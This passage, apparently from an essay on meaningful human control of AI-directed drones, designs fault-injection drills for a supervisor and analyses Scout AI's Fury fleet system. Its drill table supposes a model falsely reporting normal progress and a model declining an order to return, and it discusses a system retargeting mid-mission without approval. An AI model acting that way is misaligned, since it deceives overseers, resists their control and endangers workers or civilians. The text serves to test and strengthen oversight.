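*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators in Ukraine found an Nvidia computer with unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. Investigators can learn from readable code what a drone was looking for, but not who sent it there or what that person knew about the area. Because armed forces have good reason to encrypt such software against the enemy, it is even more important that they keep their own records where a court can obtain them.

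### Turning the standard into a test

The most direct way to find out whether a supervisor has control is to introduce a fault without warning and see whether they stop it. A supervisor who notices the fault has caught it only if the right override takes effect in time to prevent harm.

The solar-farm company can use the simulated fifth drone from its daily training, and for drills with a real aircraft it needs a safety pilot who knows about the faults. The set might look like this:

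| Injected fault | What it tests | Counts as caught if |
|---|---|---|
| Drone enters the wrong row and the model reports normal progress | Noticing despite a reassuring message | A hold takes effect before the row's end |
| Model declines an order to return | Control without the model's agreement | The supervisor uses the direct link in time |
| Workers walk into an approved row | Response to a new human reason | The drone stops before it is above them |
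| Two drones turn towards the road | Capacity under a common fault | Both stop before the road |
| Unusual but correct detour | Restraint | The supervisor checks and lets it continue |

The harmless detours matter because a supervisor who stops everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The company should report needless interventions separately, so that it can see how many the supervisor made to reach the detection rate.

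A small number of drills is weak evidence that a supervisor catches faults reliably. If a supervisor misses a share *m* of faults, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence. For 20 faults caught out of 20, it is about 14%. To show a miss rate below 1%, the supervisor has to catch 299 faults in a row.

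| Miss rate to rule out | Drills needed with no miss | Drills needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to fix the number of drills beforehand. If it keeps adding drills until the result looks good enough, the confidence level no longer holds.

The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the supervisor is the last protection. Suppose the LLM pilot makes a dangerous mistake that no automatic limit stops in one flight out of 1,000, and the company makes 24 flights every day. At a miss rate of 14%, one such mistake gets past the supervisor about every ten months. At 5%, this happens about once every two years or slightly longer, and at 1%, less than once every eleven years. Halving the number of dangerous mistakes has the same effect as halving the miss rate, and may be much easier than running 299 drills.

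These calculations assume that the drills resemble real faults and that one result doesn't influence the next, and neither assumption is quite true. Supervisors who expect a hidden fault every day are more alert than those who haven't seen one for months, so the measured miss rate will tend to be too low. An overall rate also hides differences between kinds of fault. If the company divides 299 drills evenly among five kinds, each gets about 60, which is enough to show a miss rate below 5% for that kind but far too few to show one below 1%.

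A perfect score would show that the supervisor can stop the drones, but it wouldn't test the standard's tracing condition. To check that, the company can give the log of a drill to somebody who wasn't there and ask who approved the movement, who set the limits, and whether those people understood what they were permitting. If that person can't tell from the log, an investigator couldn't either.

### Four inspection drones

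Suppose the solar-farm company runs 100 drills with hidden faults over several months, and the supervisor catches 97. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below about 7.6%, which the company had decided to accept. But all three misses were among the 20 drills in which workers walked into an approved row. For that fault, the true miss rate could be as high as 34%.

The company does well on tracing, one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, because the supervisor holds final authority, has a direct link to every autopilot and works with limits that named people set. It fails on tracking, the other condition, in only one place. The presence of workers is among the company's strongest reasons for moving a drone, but the arrangement responds to it only when the supervisor happens to look.

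Telling the supervisor to look harder would be a clear example of the crumple zone, because the supervisor would be blamed for missing a worker but would be no less likely to miss one. A better fix would be to connect the site gate to the safety server, so that opening the gate puts drones near the affected rows on hold. The company would then repeat the 20 drills, or preferably run 59. Until it has done so, it can claim meaningful control over flights on an empty site, but not over flights with people in the rows.

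### A commander and a mixed fleet

In February 2026, Scout AI (2026), a US defence company, presented Fury, a system that directs several drones and a ground vehicle. A commander states an objective in ordinary words. A foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) writes a plan and submits it for approval. It then assigns each vehicle a task, monitors the telemetry and video, and changes the plan as the situation changes. When one drone found the target vehicle in the demonstration, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps by itself. This account comes from the company's press release, and no independent test supports it.

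Scout AI describes the human operator as in the loop, which is correct for the original plan. But if the model can change the plan without a new approval, the commander is on the loop from then on, and the press release doesn't specify which changes need approval. The system counts as semi-autonomous under the US directive if the commander selected the target vehicle. If Fury could replace that target with another vehicle during the mission, the system would become an autonomous weapon mid-flight, and a different review would apply.

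The four properties expose the same weak point, which is changes made after the commander approves the plan. The commander is responsible for what the approved plan contains, but can be responsible for later changes only if he or she sees them in time and can refuse them. For a new route to the same target, a notice and a veto might be enough. A new target should need a new approval, and if the link fails before the approval arrives, the attack should not take place. Scout AI says that its software works with degraded communications, but under this rule the user might have to forgo attacks on new targets in those conditions.

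A fair test of the control would replace the target with a similar civilian lorry after the commander had approved the plan, place people beside the target shortly before the strike, or cut the link while the model was reassigning a drone. The control would pass only if the commander stopped the attack in time or the system refused to continue without an answer from the commander.

The statistics are less useful here than at the solar farm because an enemy will study the supervisor's habits and look for a deception that the drills left out. Catching 299 faults on a test range therefore doesn't show that the supervisor will miss at most 1% in a war. An officer also can't accept some rate of wrong attacks the way the solar-farm company accepts an occasional wrong row. To claim meaningful control over such a fleet, a commander has to rely less on catching mistakes and more on forbidding the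 model to take certain actions without a new human decision, starting with the choice of a target.
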